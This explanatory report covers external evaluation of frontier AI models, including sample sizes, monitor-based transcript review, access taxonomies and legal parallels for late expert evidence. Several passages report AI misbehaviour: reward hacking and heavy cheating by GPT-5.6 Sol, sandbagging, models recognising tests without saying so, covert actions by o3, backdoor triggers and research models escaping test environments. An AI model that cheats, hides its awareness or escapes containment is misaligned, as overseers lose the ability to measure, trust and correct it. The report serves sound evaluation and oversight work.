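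The row on evaluation awareness is optimistic because it assumes that the evaluator can tell which runs the model recognised as tests, discard them and treat the rest as typical. A model may recognise a test without saying so, as Anthropic suspected of Claude Opus 4.6, and the tests it doesn't recognise may differ from the situations that matter. METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could identify METR's tasks as tests fairly easily. If a model recognises every run as a test, repeating the runs will not help.

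The last row is there because running one scenario 300 times bounds the rate only for that scenario. METR attributes much of the uncertainty in its time horizons to the choice of tasks, and running the same tasks again would not reduce that uncertainty. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford University who works on AI evaluation, told NPR that moving from a single model to a system of several agents adds many more sources of variation.

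Published evaluations of rare behaviour often use far fewer than 300 samples. METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ten times on each of three scenarios that tempt a model to commit blackmail, leak information or let a person die. The model never took the harmful action, but with only ten runs per scenario, a rate of up to 26% remains plausible in any one of them. METR said its sample of transcripts was too limited for confident conclusions.

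Small samples are enough for other questions. SecureBio repeated most of its biology tests on GPT-5.5 ten times or more, which gave an average score of 52.0% on its virology test, with a margin of 0.3 points. Showing that a model *can* do something takes even fewer runs. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network that the designers built without any deliberate way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 tests on this network and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every one. The successes show that the newer model can break in. If the older model also had 12 independent attempts, its true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 22%.

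### Automated review of transcripts

Evaluators can cut reading time by having another model screen the transcripts first. METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to search 385 runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for reward hacking, where a model gets a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. The monitor flagged 27 runs, and METR's staff confirmed 14 of them by hand. At 20 minutes each, reading all 385 transcripts would have taken 128 hours, while reading the 27 flagged ones took about 9. Scoring the 14 confirmed runs as failures lowered GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes.

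The monitor may miss misbehavior. When METR tested its monitor on known examples, it caught 95% of reward hacking by other models but only 79% of artificial examples of reasoning about sandbagging. If the misses are random, an evaluator can compensate with a larger sample. With a monitor that catches 79% of cases, about 380 clean runs provide as much evidence as 300 checked by readers who miss nothing. But the monitor could miss every case if a new model misbehaves in a way that the examples did not include. People could check a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, though reading even 50 would take almost 17 hours.

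According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), automated review caught many cases of cheating by GPT-5 and helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR expected extending the method to more capable models to take considerable work.

### What evaluators have left undone

Evaluators seldom say they omitted something for lack of time. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a comparison of developers' reports on chemical and biological tests, notes that pre-deployment testing sometimes happens under significant time constraints. In the clearest cases, Apollo Research withheld a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 and SecureBio reduced the scope of its GPT-6 Astra evaluation.

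In other reports, the evaluator mentions a gap and gives a different reason or none. SecureBio did not systematically test whether jailbreaks could defeat GPT-5.5's safeguards, and did not explain why. It therefore could not tell whether the safeguards would stop a highly motivated user. METR could not complete a like-for-like comparison of scaffolds for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and attributed this to infrastructure. It also left out the risk that a model might sabotage work inside the company that built it, partly because a convincing assessment might require much closer collaboration with the developer.

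Evaluators sometimes run missing tests after launch. SecureBio did this for the biology safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. Restricting the launch to a first group of customers reduced the danger, but the result came too late to affect the decision to give them access.

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, and that they usually lack time to design new methods, adapt old ones, build tailored scaffolds or repeat failed tests. METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a partial exception. METR was able to rerun its tests within two weeks because it already had its task suite and a scaffold that it had refined on earlier models.

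### Does more effort change the results?

The best way to find out how long a sound evaluation takes would be to give one team a model and compare its findings after three, ten and twenty days. The measurements that METR and SecureBio report vary tokens, scaffolds or safeguards instead, so none of them isolates the effect of time. They do give some idea of which kinds of effort improve an evaluation.

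METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max made productive use of its token budget, but that the gains were modest beyond 5 million tokens per attempt, less than a sixth of what METR allowed. An evaluator with one good scaffold and limited computing power would have reached a similar result.

The choice of scaffold made a much larger difference. The model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's own scaffold. METR's preliminary estimate with Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, was less than an hour. The two sets of tasks were not identical, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, an evaluator who had time to try only Codex would probably have reported less than half the time horizon that METR found. METR suspected that Codex suits a different kind of work from the tasks METR used.

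For questions that test knowledge, the scaffold may hardly matter. On SecureBio's test of rare expert knowledge in biology, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 68% both with and without the Codex software. On the task of evading DNA screening, the result depended on the version of the model. The launch candidate refused outright, while a version without safeguards set a new high score. More time with the launch candidate would not have given SecureBio that result unless it had found a way around the refusals.

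### When more days do not help

Extra runs bring diminishing returns. The first 300 clean runs bring the upper bound down to 1%, the next 300 bring it to 0.5%, and reaching 0.25% takes another 600. More runs also can't fix an unsuitable test. When METR discarded the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks. Repeating those tasks might have produced more cheating. METR believes the wording of instructions and the prompts in the scaffold can affect how often a model cheats, so revising them would have been a better use of extra days.

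Evaluations may be limited by a shortage of experts rather than of access time. Three experts at SecureBio spent a total of about 22 hours on open-ended conversations with GPT-5.5, or roughly one working day each, during an eight-day access window. They had other work that week, and the figure excludes automated tests, but it suggests that evaluators can run out of expert hours before their access ends. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. A longer access window helps little if the same specialists have to test another company's model that week.

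Limited computing power and equipment failures can also constrain an evaluation. At 32 million tokens per attempt, METR's 385 runs could have used as many as 12.3 billion tokens. EconoTimes reports that GPT-6 Astra had completed 11 tests on the simulated network when an infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. Developers can test on a much larger scale. OpenAI compared the behaviour of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex. An outside evaluator with 50 parallel runs of 8 hours each would need 360 days to complete 54,000 tasks, although OpenAI's tasks may have been much shorter.

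Charnock and colleagues suggest that richer information or deeper access can partly make up for a short evaluation period. They also point out that evaluators need time to use either, so handing over hundreds of pages two days before the deadline does little to help.

Some risks cannot be caught by any test of a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is working to become an embedded evaluator, but a longer test just before release would have come too late in that case.

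## What access and data does an outsider need to check a result?

Suppose a developer reports that its new model completes 40% of a set of hacking tasks. An outsider could accept that figure, read the records of the runs, rescore the runs, repeat the test, or design a different test. Each option requires different access and data from the developer and leaves different mistakes undetected.

| Check | What the outsider needs | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
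|---|---|---|---|
| Accept an attestation | A specific statement from the developer | A large conflict between inside and outside results | Anything the developer overlooked or left out |
| Read the transcripts | Complete records of the runs, including written reasoning | Cheating, broken tasks, refusals mistaken for inability | Runs that the developer withheld |
| Rescore the runs | Transcripts, final outputs and scoring code | Scoring bugs and debatable rules | Poor elicitation |
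| Rerun the evaluation | The same model and the full test set-up | Lucky or selected runs | A test that measures the wrong thing |
| Run a new evaluation | The model, information about it and enough time | Abilities and behaviour outside the original test | Whatever the new test also leaves out |

OpenAI attested that METR's findings on GPT-5 did not contradict the company's internal results. Charnock and colleagues class this attestation as a minimal form of disclosure. It could be true even if OpenAI had never tested some of the abilities METR examined, because OpenAI would then have no results on those abilities for METR to contradict. OpenAI could have made the statement more useful by naming the internal tests, giving their scores and defining how large a gap would count as a contradiction.

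The public often has only the developer's account, even of serious incidents. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, credits the companies for reporting this but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

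### Rescoring GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 show how much a result can depend on scoring. METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Because the model cheated so often, METR calculated the result under three scoring rules.

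| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer noted that under this rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If cheating counted as success, GPT-5.6 Sol would be rated as able to do tasks that take a person nearly seven weeks of full-time work. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that this figure is beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable. The 71-hour estimate is also far longer than any task in the set, so METR had to extrapolate.

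The rule for counting cheating can change the result. Suppose a model attempts an eight-hour task ten times. It succeeds without cheating in four runs, fails without cheating in three and cheats in the other three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% (four out of seven) if the evaluator discards those runs. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so the same ten runs suggest a horizon below eight hours under the first rule and above eight hours under the other two.

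None of the three rules is plainly right. If the model had worked honestly, each run with cheating would have either succeeded or failed, so the low and high figures roughly bracket what it could have done. Discarding those runs assumes that the model would have done as well in them as in its honest attempts at the same task, which is too generous if it cheats mostly when it is stuck. Discarding also left METR with no data for several long tasks, as R&D World reported, which helps explain why the confidence interval is so wide.

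An outsider with a list of runs, each marked as an honest success, an honest failure or a case of cheating, could recalculate all three figures. The outsider would also need the transcripts to check whether METR had marked the runs correctly. METR said that the measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours" could not have worked out the other figures or known that there was a problem. METR published all three, but a less careful evaluator could have applied its usual rule and reported a single, fairly reassuring number.

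Tribunals face a similar problem when an expert submits a printout without the working spreadsheet behind it.

### What a rerun needs

Rescoring uses only existing runs, so an outsider has to repeat the evaluation to find out whether those runs were typical. A small difference from the original set-up can change the score.

| Item | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact checkpoint | The outsider tests a version with different training |
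| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) | The model refuses requests that it accepted in the original test |
| Sampling settings, such as randomness, output limits and number of attempts | The model gets more or fewer chances to succeed |
| Tools | The model can search the web or run code in only one of the tests |
| Scaffold | The model loses track of a long task that it could otherwise finish |
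| Tasks | The outsider uses an easier or corrected version |
| Scoring code | The same answer passes in one test and fails in the other |
| Failed and discarded runs | The outsider cannot tell whether the published runs are typical |

An outsider also needs to know how many attempts the model had at each task, which is easy to overlook. A model that solves a task in 20% of single attempts will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10). Two evaluators could therefore report 20% and 89% for the same model and both be correct. The scaffold can matter as much. METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did much worse with OpenAI's Codex scaffold than with METR's own.

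An outsider needs the failed and discarded runs because a developer could otherwise report only the result it prefers. Suppose a developer runs a dangerous-capability test five times and the scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of three points. Publishing only the lowest score would understate the model's average by about 3.5 points, which may be enough to keep the model under a safety threshold. Developers also discard runs for innocent reasons, such as a server crash, but crashes may be more common on long tasks, so leaving those runs out can change the mix of tasks behind the score.

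Even a perfect rerun of an evaluation will rarely give the same score. If a model succeeds in half of its independent attempts, two sets of 100 attempts can easily differ by up to 14 percentage points by chance. The outsider and the developer should therefore agree beforehand how large a difference counts as a failed replication. Otherwise the developer can dismiss a real discrepancy as noise, or the outsider can report an error that isn't there.

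The outsider also needs the checkpoint to remain available. Charnock and colleagues call for stable access, meaning that evaluators can keep using the same model after the developer replaces it with an update. They argue that this also makes it harder for developers to publish only their best runs. If a developer deletes a release candidate soon after launch, no one can repeat its published results, however detailed the system card is.

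### Three kinds of access and three levels

Charnock and colleagues published a taxonomy in January 2026 that separates model access, model information and time. Companies and evaluators had no common way to describe these, so a phrase like "pre-release access" could mean very different arrangements.

Model access ranges from black-box through grey-box to white-box. With grey-box access, an evaluator might receive log-probabilities, which give the likelihood the model assigned to each possible next token. White-box access adds activations (the internal values the model computes while processing a text) and gradients (which measure how small internal changes would affect its output).

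Model information covers training data, the set-up in which customers will use the model, the developer's own evaluations, and safeguards. The taxonomy has minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels for each. For internal evaluations, the minimal level consists of assertions, such as OpenAI's attestation to METR. The substantial level adds methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals, and the comprehensive level includes full reports and red-teaming transcripts.

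Charnock and colleagues then combine the three kinds of access into three levels, AL1 to AL3. Each includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to checkpoints and a helpful-only version; written reasoning; filters on or off | Topics in the training data, system prompt, tools, assertions about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and models with low systemic risk |
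| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control of sampling, log-probabilities, filter responses | Non-public tool configurations, sampling settings, detailed test methods | At least 20 business days | Large gains in capability |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, custom training objectives, direct access to filters | Breakdown of training data, scaffold design, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

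The authors believe these levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice. But they admit that the code is open to interpretation and that they had only public information about current access.

Most outside evaluations with a published length lasted less than 20 business days, so they would miss AL1, the lowest level, on time alone. The authors consider AL2 clearly within reach because companies have already provided many of its elements separately. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government testers several versions of their safety filters, known vulnerabilities, and details of how the safeguards worked. As of January 2026, the authors had found no outside evaluator with white-box access to a closed model.

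The definitions of the levels are not fully consistent. Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as giving evaluators too little time to rerun tests or design new ones, yet AL1 and AL2 have the same 20-day minimum. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, adopt the same three levels but change what they mean, putting raw written reasoning and system prompts in AL2. A developer that promised "AL1 access" would therefore still have to list what it was providing.

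The levels also don't match up neatly with the five kinds of check. An outsider who wants to read the developer's own test transcripts needs AL3 information but no access to the model. Rerunning a developer's agent test requires the scaffold design, which is also AL3 information, but ordinary black-box queries may be enough to run the model. Charnock and colleagues allow for such mixtures and suggest treating the taxonomy as a menu. A developer could help outsiders check a published result more by sharing transcripts and code than by giving them access to the model's internals.

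### Why one kind of access cannot replace another

Deeper access, such as access to log-probabilities, can partly make up for a shorter evaluation. Suppose a model picks the dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. An evaluator who can only sample answers needs about 900 samples to estimate that rate to within three percentage points. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can read the rate from a single query. Log-probabilities help much less with a long agent task, in which the model makes thousands of choices and each one affects the next.

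But Charnock and colleagues conclude that the three kinds of access do not appear to be substitutes, because each lets an evaluator answer questions that the others don't. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. Suppose the trigger is one sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are a trillion possible sequences, so an evaluator who tried a million at random would have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. More days of testing would hardly help, and even the full training data and the developer's description of intended behaviour might not reveal the trigger. An evaluator who can study the model's internals has other ways to search for it.

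An evaluator who receives a model's activations has to build tools to interpret them and then check that the tools work on that model. If a developer grants white-box access for three days, this work uses up part of the time available for the evaluation itself.

### What deeper access has found

Charnock and colleagues cite research in which attacks on a model's internal numerical values, or further training of the model, exposed harmful abilities that ordinary prompting had missed. Most of this work used models whose weights anyone can download, because outsiders could not run such experiments on closed models. The research is strong evidence that prompting can miss harmful abilities, but weaker evidence of how much it misses in any particular commercial model.

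The evidence on closed models comes mainly from developers and their partners. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) uses it to argue that evaluation awareness has made black-box tests for scheming unreliable. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of the model o3. Removing passages in which the model considered whether it was being tested raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. The two comparisons have different baselines, so the figures are not on a single scale, but both changes were in the expected direction. An evaluator with standard black-box access could have read o3's reasoning, if OpenAI allowed it, but could not have edited it.

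An evaluator who reads only a model's reasoning may miss most cases in which the model recognises a test. Using probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's activations, Anthropic found signs that Claude Mythos Preview recognised a test without saying so in 6.5% of cases, about eight times the 0.8% in which it mentioned a test. A newer method that translates activations into text found signs of unstated recognition 16% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns it associated with test recognition in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased.

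The experiments show that evaluation awareness can change a model's behaviour, and that an evaluator who relies on transcripts will sometimes miss that awareness. This makes it hard to trust a black-box test that finds no scheming. Apollo Research concludes that evaluators must assume awareness is always present and always affects black-box results, which goes further than the figures support. A probe may respond to the artificial style of a test prompt rather than to the model recognising a test, and a model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently.

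Apollo recommends that evaluators receive at least the model's raw written reasoning, its activations, fine-tuning access, versions with fewer safeguards, and relevant tools. If a developer can suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested, Apollo wants outsiders to get an interface that lets them do the same. More generally, it proposes parity, meaning that outside evaluators get the same kinds of access as the developer's own evaluators unless the developer can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works equally well. Parity covers new methods without anyone having to revise a list. However, outsiders can only claim it if they know which methods the developer used, and it gives them no access if the developer chose not to investigate.

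METR could already detect cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol's runs but had trouble deciding how to score it, so white-box access would not have been the obvious remedy.

### Protecting the model's secrets

Developers have good reasons to be careful with access. *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from the American government agency NTIA, recorded the objection that outsiders could endanger trade secrets and the controls that prevent misuse. Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, list seven categories of security risk, including model theft, stolen login details and accounts that stay active after the work has ended. They drew on workshops with 39 experts, some from AI companies, and received funding from Google. They acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that their examples do not necessarily come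 from third-party evaluations.

One of their examples did begin with approved outsiders. In February 2023, Meta gave selected researchers copies of its LLaMA model, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Evaluations seldom require a developer to let copies leave its control.

A restricted interface avoids this by keeping the weights on the developer's servers. The evaluator can request activations or train a modified version remotely, and the developer can log each operation. Some secrets may still leak. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture. Query limits make this harder but also reduce the sample an evaluator can collect. The evaluator can use only the operations the developer built into the interface, and has to trust that the model behind it is the checkpoint the developer named.

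In principle, a developer could settle that last point with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that a particular model produced an output without revealing the model. Charnock and colleagues say that such privacy-preserving tools must probably become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before companies can rely on them at scale.

Accounts that expire automatically address the risk that someone forgets to revoke access. But evaluators then can't rerun a test six months later unless the developer agrees to reopen the accounts, so the original contract should cover later replication.

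### Hazardous material and private tests

Transcripts can contain dangerous information. A record of a model helping to design a pathogen may be the best evidence of what the model can do, but it could also help someone make the pathogen. A helpful-only model carries a similar risk, because a malicious evaluator could use it for a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues suggest redacting details that the result does not depend on and giving the most sensitive reports only to evaluators with strong security. Redaction works when an outsider needs to check a score or a method, but less well when they need to check whether the model's instructions were correct, because an expert has to read the dangerous details to judge that.

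Developers can also let evaluators read documents in a supervised room on site, without taking anything away. Other industries use such rooms routinely. Reading is slow, though, and evaluators who cannot bring their own software cannot speed it up with automated review. They may also be unable to quote what they found.

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions private. A developer could store questions sent through its interface and train later models on them, and those models might then score well on a safety test because they had seen the answers. Under zero data retention, the developer agrees not to keep the evaluator's queries or the model's replies. The Future of Life Institute recorded such an arrangement for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

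An evaluator has to take zero data retention on trust, because it normally cannot confirm that no copies remain. Zero retention also removes logs that the developer might use to detect misuse, and leaves the evaluator with the only record of the runs. If the developer disputes a finding, the evaluator has to share some transcripts, which reveals part of its test. The evaluator could release a few examples and keep the other tasks private, but then the developer can check only part of the result.

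A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer where the developer's model and the evaluator's test can run together without either side seeing the other's material, and only an agreed output leaves. Charnock and colleagues note that current versions still require all parties to be online at the same time. Releasing only a score would leave the evaluator in the same position as someone who saw only "11.3 hours" for GPT-5.6 Sol, but releasing full transcripts would also release the hazardous material in them. One compromise would be to release the outcome of each run with a label for cheating or refusal, and let both sides inspect a random sample of transcripts under supervision.

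Charnock and colleagues expect that companies can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as a dedicated contact person to reduce the strain on staff. Hurel and colleagues also reject blanket restrictions and favour protections suited to each evaluation. Both positions seem reasonable for transcripts, scoring code and grey-box access through an interface. White-box access to a closed model has a much shorter track record, so confidence that the safeguards will work there is based largely on analogy.

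### Why access is not evidence

In autumn 2026 the largest companies promised outsiders more access, including to staff and internal systems. Anthropic began to give METR employee-like access, while OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors that, according to thezvi, provide less than that. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that such arrangements produce useful results. Any ranking of access levels needs the correction in that title, because an evaluator can have every permission in AL3 and still run a test that does not support the conclusion.

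*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) suggests a simple check of whether what the test measured matches exactly what someone is claiming. One of its examples is GPQA, a respected set of science questions. People often use GPQA scores to support inflated claims about reasoning, and a claim can be inflated even when the questions are sound and the scores are accurate.

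Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, makes the same point with an example from biology. Researchers who find less of a protein in treated cells might claim that the treatment suppresses its production. But the cells could instead be breaking the protein down faster, and access to the raw images would not show which explanation is right, so the researchers would need a different experiment. Similarly, an outsider could rerun a multiple-choice virology test perfectly and still not know whether the model would help a beginner in a laboratory.

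Results may also not hold in new conditions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative beyond the test's specific settings.

Evaluators can avoid asking for access they don't need by starting from the claim they want to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes assessments in which outsiders try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring system catches 95% of attempted sabotage. To test this, an evaluator needs the monitor, its alarm threshold, a varied set of sabotage attempts and the record of what the monitor flagged, but may not need the main model's weights. If the developer instead claims that the model has no tendency to sabotage anything, the evaluator has a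 much stronger case for asking to see the model's activations.

Most readers will still have to rely on the evaluator's account. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial details, such as how it trains its models. It wants evaluators to examine that material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. The AI Evaluator Forum asks embedded evaluators to be open about their methods, findings and access, and wants companies to let them explain where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff. For a given result, an evaluator could do much of this by stating whether it read, rescored or reran the tests, and what it asked for but did not receive.

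## How do tribunals handle a late expert analysis?

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, fined BGL, the group behind the price-comparison website Compare the Market, and BGL appealed. Much of the dispute was about econometrics, the statistical analysis of economic data. In July 2021 the CMA asked the Competition Appeal Tribunal to admit an economist's report produced outside the agreed timetable. The tribunal refused on 19 July in *BGL (Holdings) Limited v Competition and Markets Authority* (2021).

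| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | The tribunal sets a timetable for expert reports, with no reply by the CMA's expert to BGL's second report |
| 4 June | BGL's expert, Ms Ralston, files that second report, which runs to more than 100 pages |
| 15 June | The experts begin meeting to list what they agree and disagree on |
| 6 July | The CMA first tells BGL that it needs to respond with new evidence |
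| 9 July | Extended deadline for the experts' joint memorandum |
| 13 July | The CMA gives BGL a new report by its expert, Mr Baker |
| 14 July | The CMA applies for permission to use the report |
| 1 November | Planned start of a three-week hearing |

Both sides agreed that if the tribunal admitted the report, BGL would need until 24 August for Ralston to answer it, and the experts would revise their memorandum by 14 September. Expert evidence would then have closed 67 days late and 48 days before the hearing. The tribunal accepted that BGL might well cope with those dates but refused to admit the report, partly because the judges had a lot to read before November and wanted the expert evidence settled early.

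The CMA said it had needed time to assess a very long report and hadn't wanted to raise the mere possibility of a further report. The tribunal had some sympathy, but thought Baker could not have taken part properly in the experts' meetings without realising that he had more to say. It thought the CMA should have applied in the first half of June. That gave the CMA about 11 days from receiving Ralston's report. This is strict, but a party can ask for a place in the timetable before it has finished its analysis.

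The tribunal also found that the CMA would lose little. It would treat everything in Ralston's report as disputed unless the CMA accepted it, so the lack of a written answer would not count as agreement, and the CMA could challenge Ralston in person at the hearing. An expert can't respond on the spot to an unfamiliar econometric analysis, so Ralston would need to see any alternative calculations beforehand. The tribunal therefore allowed the CMA to use Baker's report to give her advance notice of its questions. Any point in Baker's report that Ralston accepted under questioning would become part of her evidence, but the rest would prove nothing by itself.

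### The American rules on expert disclosure

In United States federal civil cases, Rule 26(a)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires each side to name its experts before trial. An expert hired to testify must normally sign a report containing all of the expert's opinions, the reasons for them, and the facts or data the expert considered. "Considered" is broader than "relied on", so it can cover data that the expert examined but did not use. A separate provision protects drafts of the report from disclosure.

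Unless the court or the parties set other dates, expert reports are due at least 90 days before trial. A report that only contradicts the other side's expert is due within 30 days of that expert's report. Even 30 days is longer than most published access windows for AI evaluators, who have to produce their own evidence within their window as well as assess someone else's.

Under Rule 37(c)(1), a party that fails to disclose an expert or information on time may not use that expert or information, unless the failure was "substantially justified or is harmless". The judge can also choose a different sanction, such as making the late party pay the costs it caused. In *Howe v. City of Akron* (2015), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit adopted five factors for deciding whether lateness is excusable, and other appeals courts use similar lists. The British tribunal's reasons in the BGL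 case closely match these factors, although it was not applying American law.

| Factor | Facts of the BGL case |
|---|---|
| Surprise to the other side | BGL heard of a further report a month after filing its own |
| Whether the other side can recover | Yes, with a reply and a revised joint memorandum |
| Disruption of the trial | Expert evidence would close two months late |
| Importance of the evidence | The CMA could still put its main points to Ralston |
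| Explanation for the delay | Ralston's report was long, but the CMA could have spoken up sooner |

A missed expert deadline can decide a whole case, even when no trial is close. In the Sixth Circuit's *RJ Control Consultants, Inc. v. Multiject, LLC* (2024), a software copyright dispute, the lower court had set expert deadlines but no trial date. It excluded the plaintiffs' expert and then decided the software claim for the defendants without a trial. IP Update's *Late Expert Report Dooms Copyright Case* (2024) reports that the appeals court upheld both decisions.

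Other judges allow the late analysis but give the opposing party a chance to examine it. In a 2025 case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, the opposing company argued that a replacement expert had calculated damages by an entirely different method from the original expert's. The two experts had reached roughly the same total. The judge declined to strike the new opinion and allowed the company limited extra questioning and document requests about it.

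A party can't avoid the deadline by calling new work a correction. *Program Suppliers v. Copyright Royalty Board*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in April 2020, concerned how the Board divides the fees that American cable companies pay to retransmit television programmes. Program Suppliers, a group of copyright owners, tried to file a "Third Errata" to its expert's report two weeks before a roughly five-week hearing. The document made substantial revisions using a new data set, and the Board rejected it.

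Program Suppliers complained that the Board had accepted late filings from others. The court found that the Board had consistently accepted minor corrections and refused major revisions, whoever filed them, and had allowed a minor correction from Program Suppliers itself. The Board's approach distinguishes correcting a typing error from submitting a new analysis, which the other side needs time to test.

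### When the authority keeps the working model

In the cases so far, a party submitted its own evidence late. Three older judgments concern public authorities that made decisions without letting the affected companies check the underlying analysis in time.

*Eisai v NICE*, which the Court of Appeal in London decided in 2008, concerned access to an economic model in a spreadsheet. NICE, which advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments are worth their cost, had recommended a group of Alzheimer's drugs only for patients with moderate disease. Eisai, which sold one of the drugs, wanted to test the model behind that advice. NICE gave the companies it consulted a read-only copy, so they could inspect the model but could not change an assumption and run it again.

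A simplified example with invented figures shows what they were missing. Suppose a drug costs an extra £10,000 per patient and the model assumes that it adds the equivalent of 0.25 years in full health. The cost is then £40,000 per healthy year. If the true benefit is 0.4 years, the cost falls to £25,000, which might be low enough for approval. This sum is easy to do by hand, but in a real model the inputs interact over many years of simulated illness, so a reader has to run the model to see how much the answer depends on any one of them.

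NICE argued that the companies already had enough information to comment and that releasing a working version would add time and cost. The High Court accepted that NICE's process was fair, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. It acknowledged that NICE had been unusually open in other respects, but held that the read-only copy put the companies at a significant disadvantage on a central question. NICE therefore had to release the working version and consider comments on it.

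The European Commission faced a similar objection after it blocked the delivery company UPS from buying its rival TNT Express in January 2013. The Commission had used an econometric model to predict the merger's effect on prices. It discussed earlier versions of the model with UPS but did not send the company the final version, which it adopted on 21 November 2012, 70 days before the decision. The EU's General Court annulled the decision in 2017, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in *Commission v UPS* in January 2019.

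The Commission argued that it had no duty to disclose the final model before deciding. The Court of Justice accepted that merger reviews have to move quickly, but held that a company must be able to comment on a model the Commission intends to rely on. UPS only had to show that there was even a slight chance it could have defended itself better, not that the Commission would otherwise have approved the merger. Under this standard, a company does not have to prove what it would have found in a model it never saw.

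Winning did not give UPS the company it had wanted to buy, because its competitor FedEx had bought TNT in 2016.

In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington held that an agency may not base a rule on data that, to a critical degree, only the agency knows. The US Environmental Protection Agency had adopted limits on dust from new cement plants in December 1971, relying partly on tests at existing plants. Manufacturers received the details of those tests only after the agency had adopted the limits. They then criticized the methods, and the agency did not respond adequately. The court sent the limits back for the agency to address the criticism.

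The agency kept its limits after reconsidering them, and the same court upheld them in 1975. The tests may have been sound all along, but neither the manufacturers nor the court had good grounds for believing so until someone outside the agency had been able to examine them.

### Remedies, from a reply to exclusion

Tribunals can respond to late or inaccessible evidence in several ways, listed in the table below roughly from mildest to most severe.

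| Remedy | What the other side gains | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A reply | A chance to answer in writing | The reply may call for another reply |
| Native data | Working files it can rerun and alter | Checking them takes time, and they may contain secrets |
| Confidential access for named experts | Specialists who can read restricted files | The specialists can't discuss them with colleagues |
| Adjournment | Time to check the analysis | Everyone has to wait, and the late party may benefit |
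| Reduced weight | Less reliance on evidence that nobody could test | The size of the discount is hard to see |
| Exclusion | Protection from the late evidence | The tribunal may lose something true and important |

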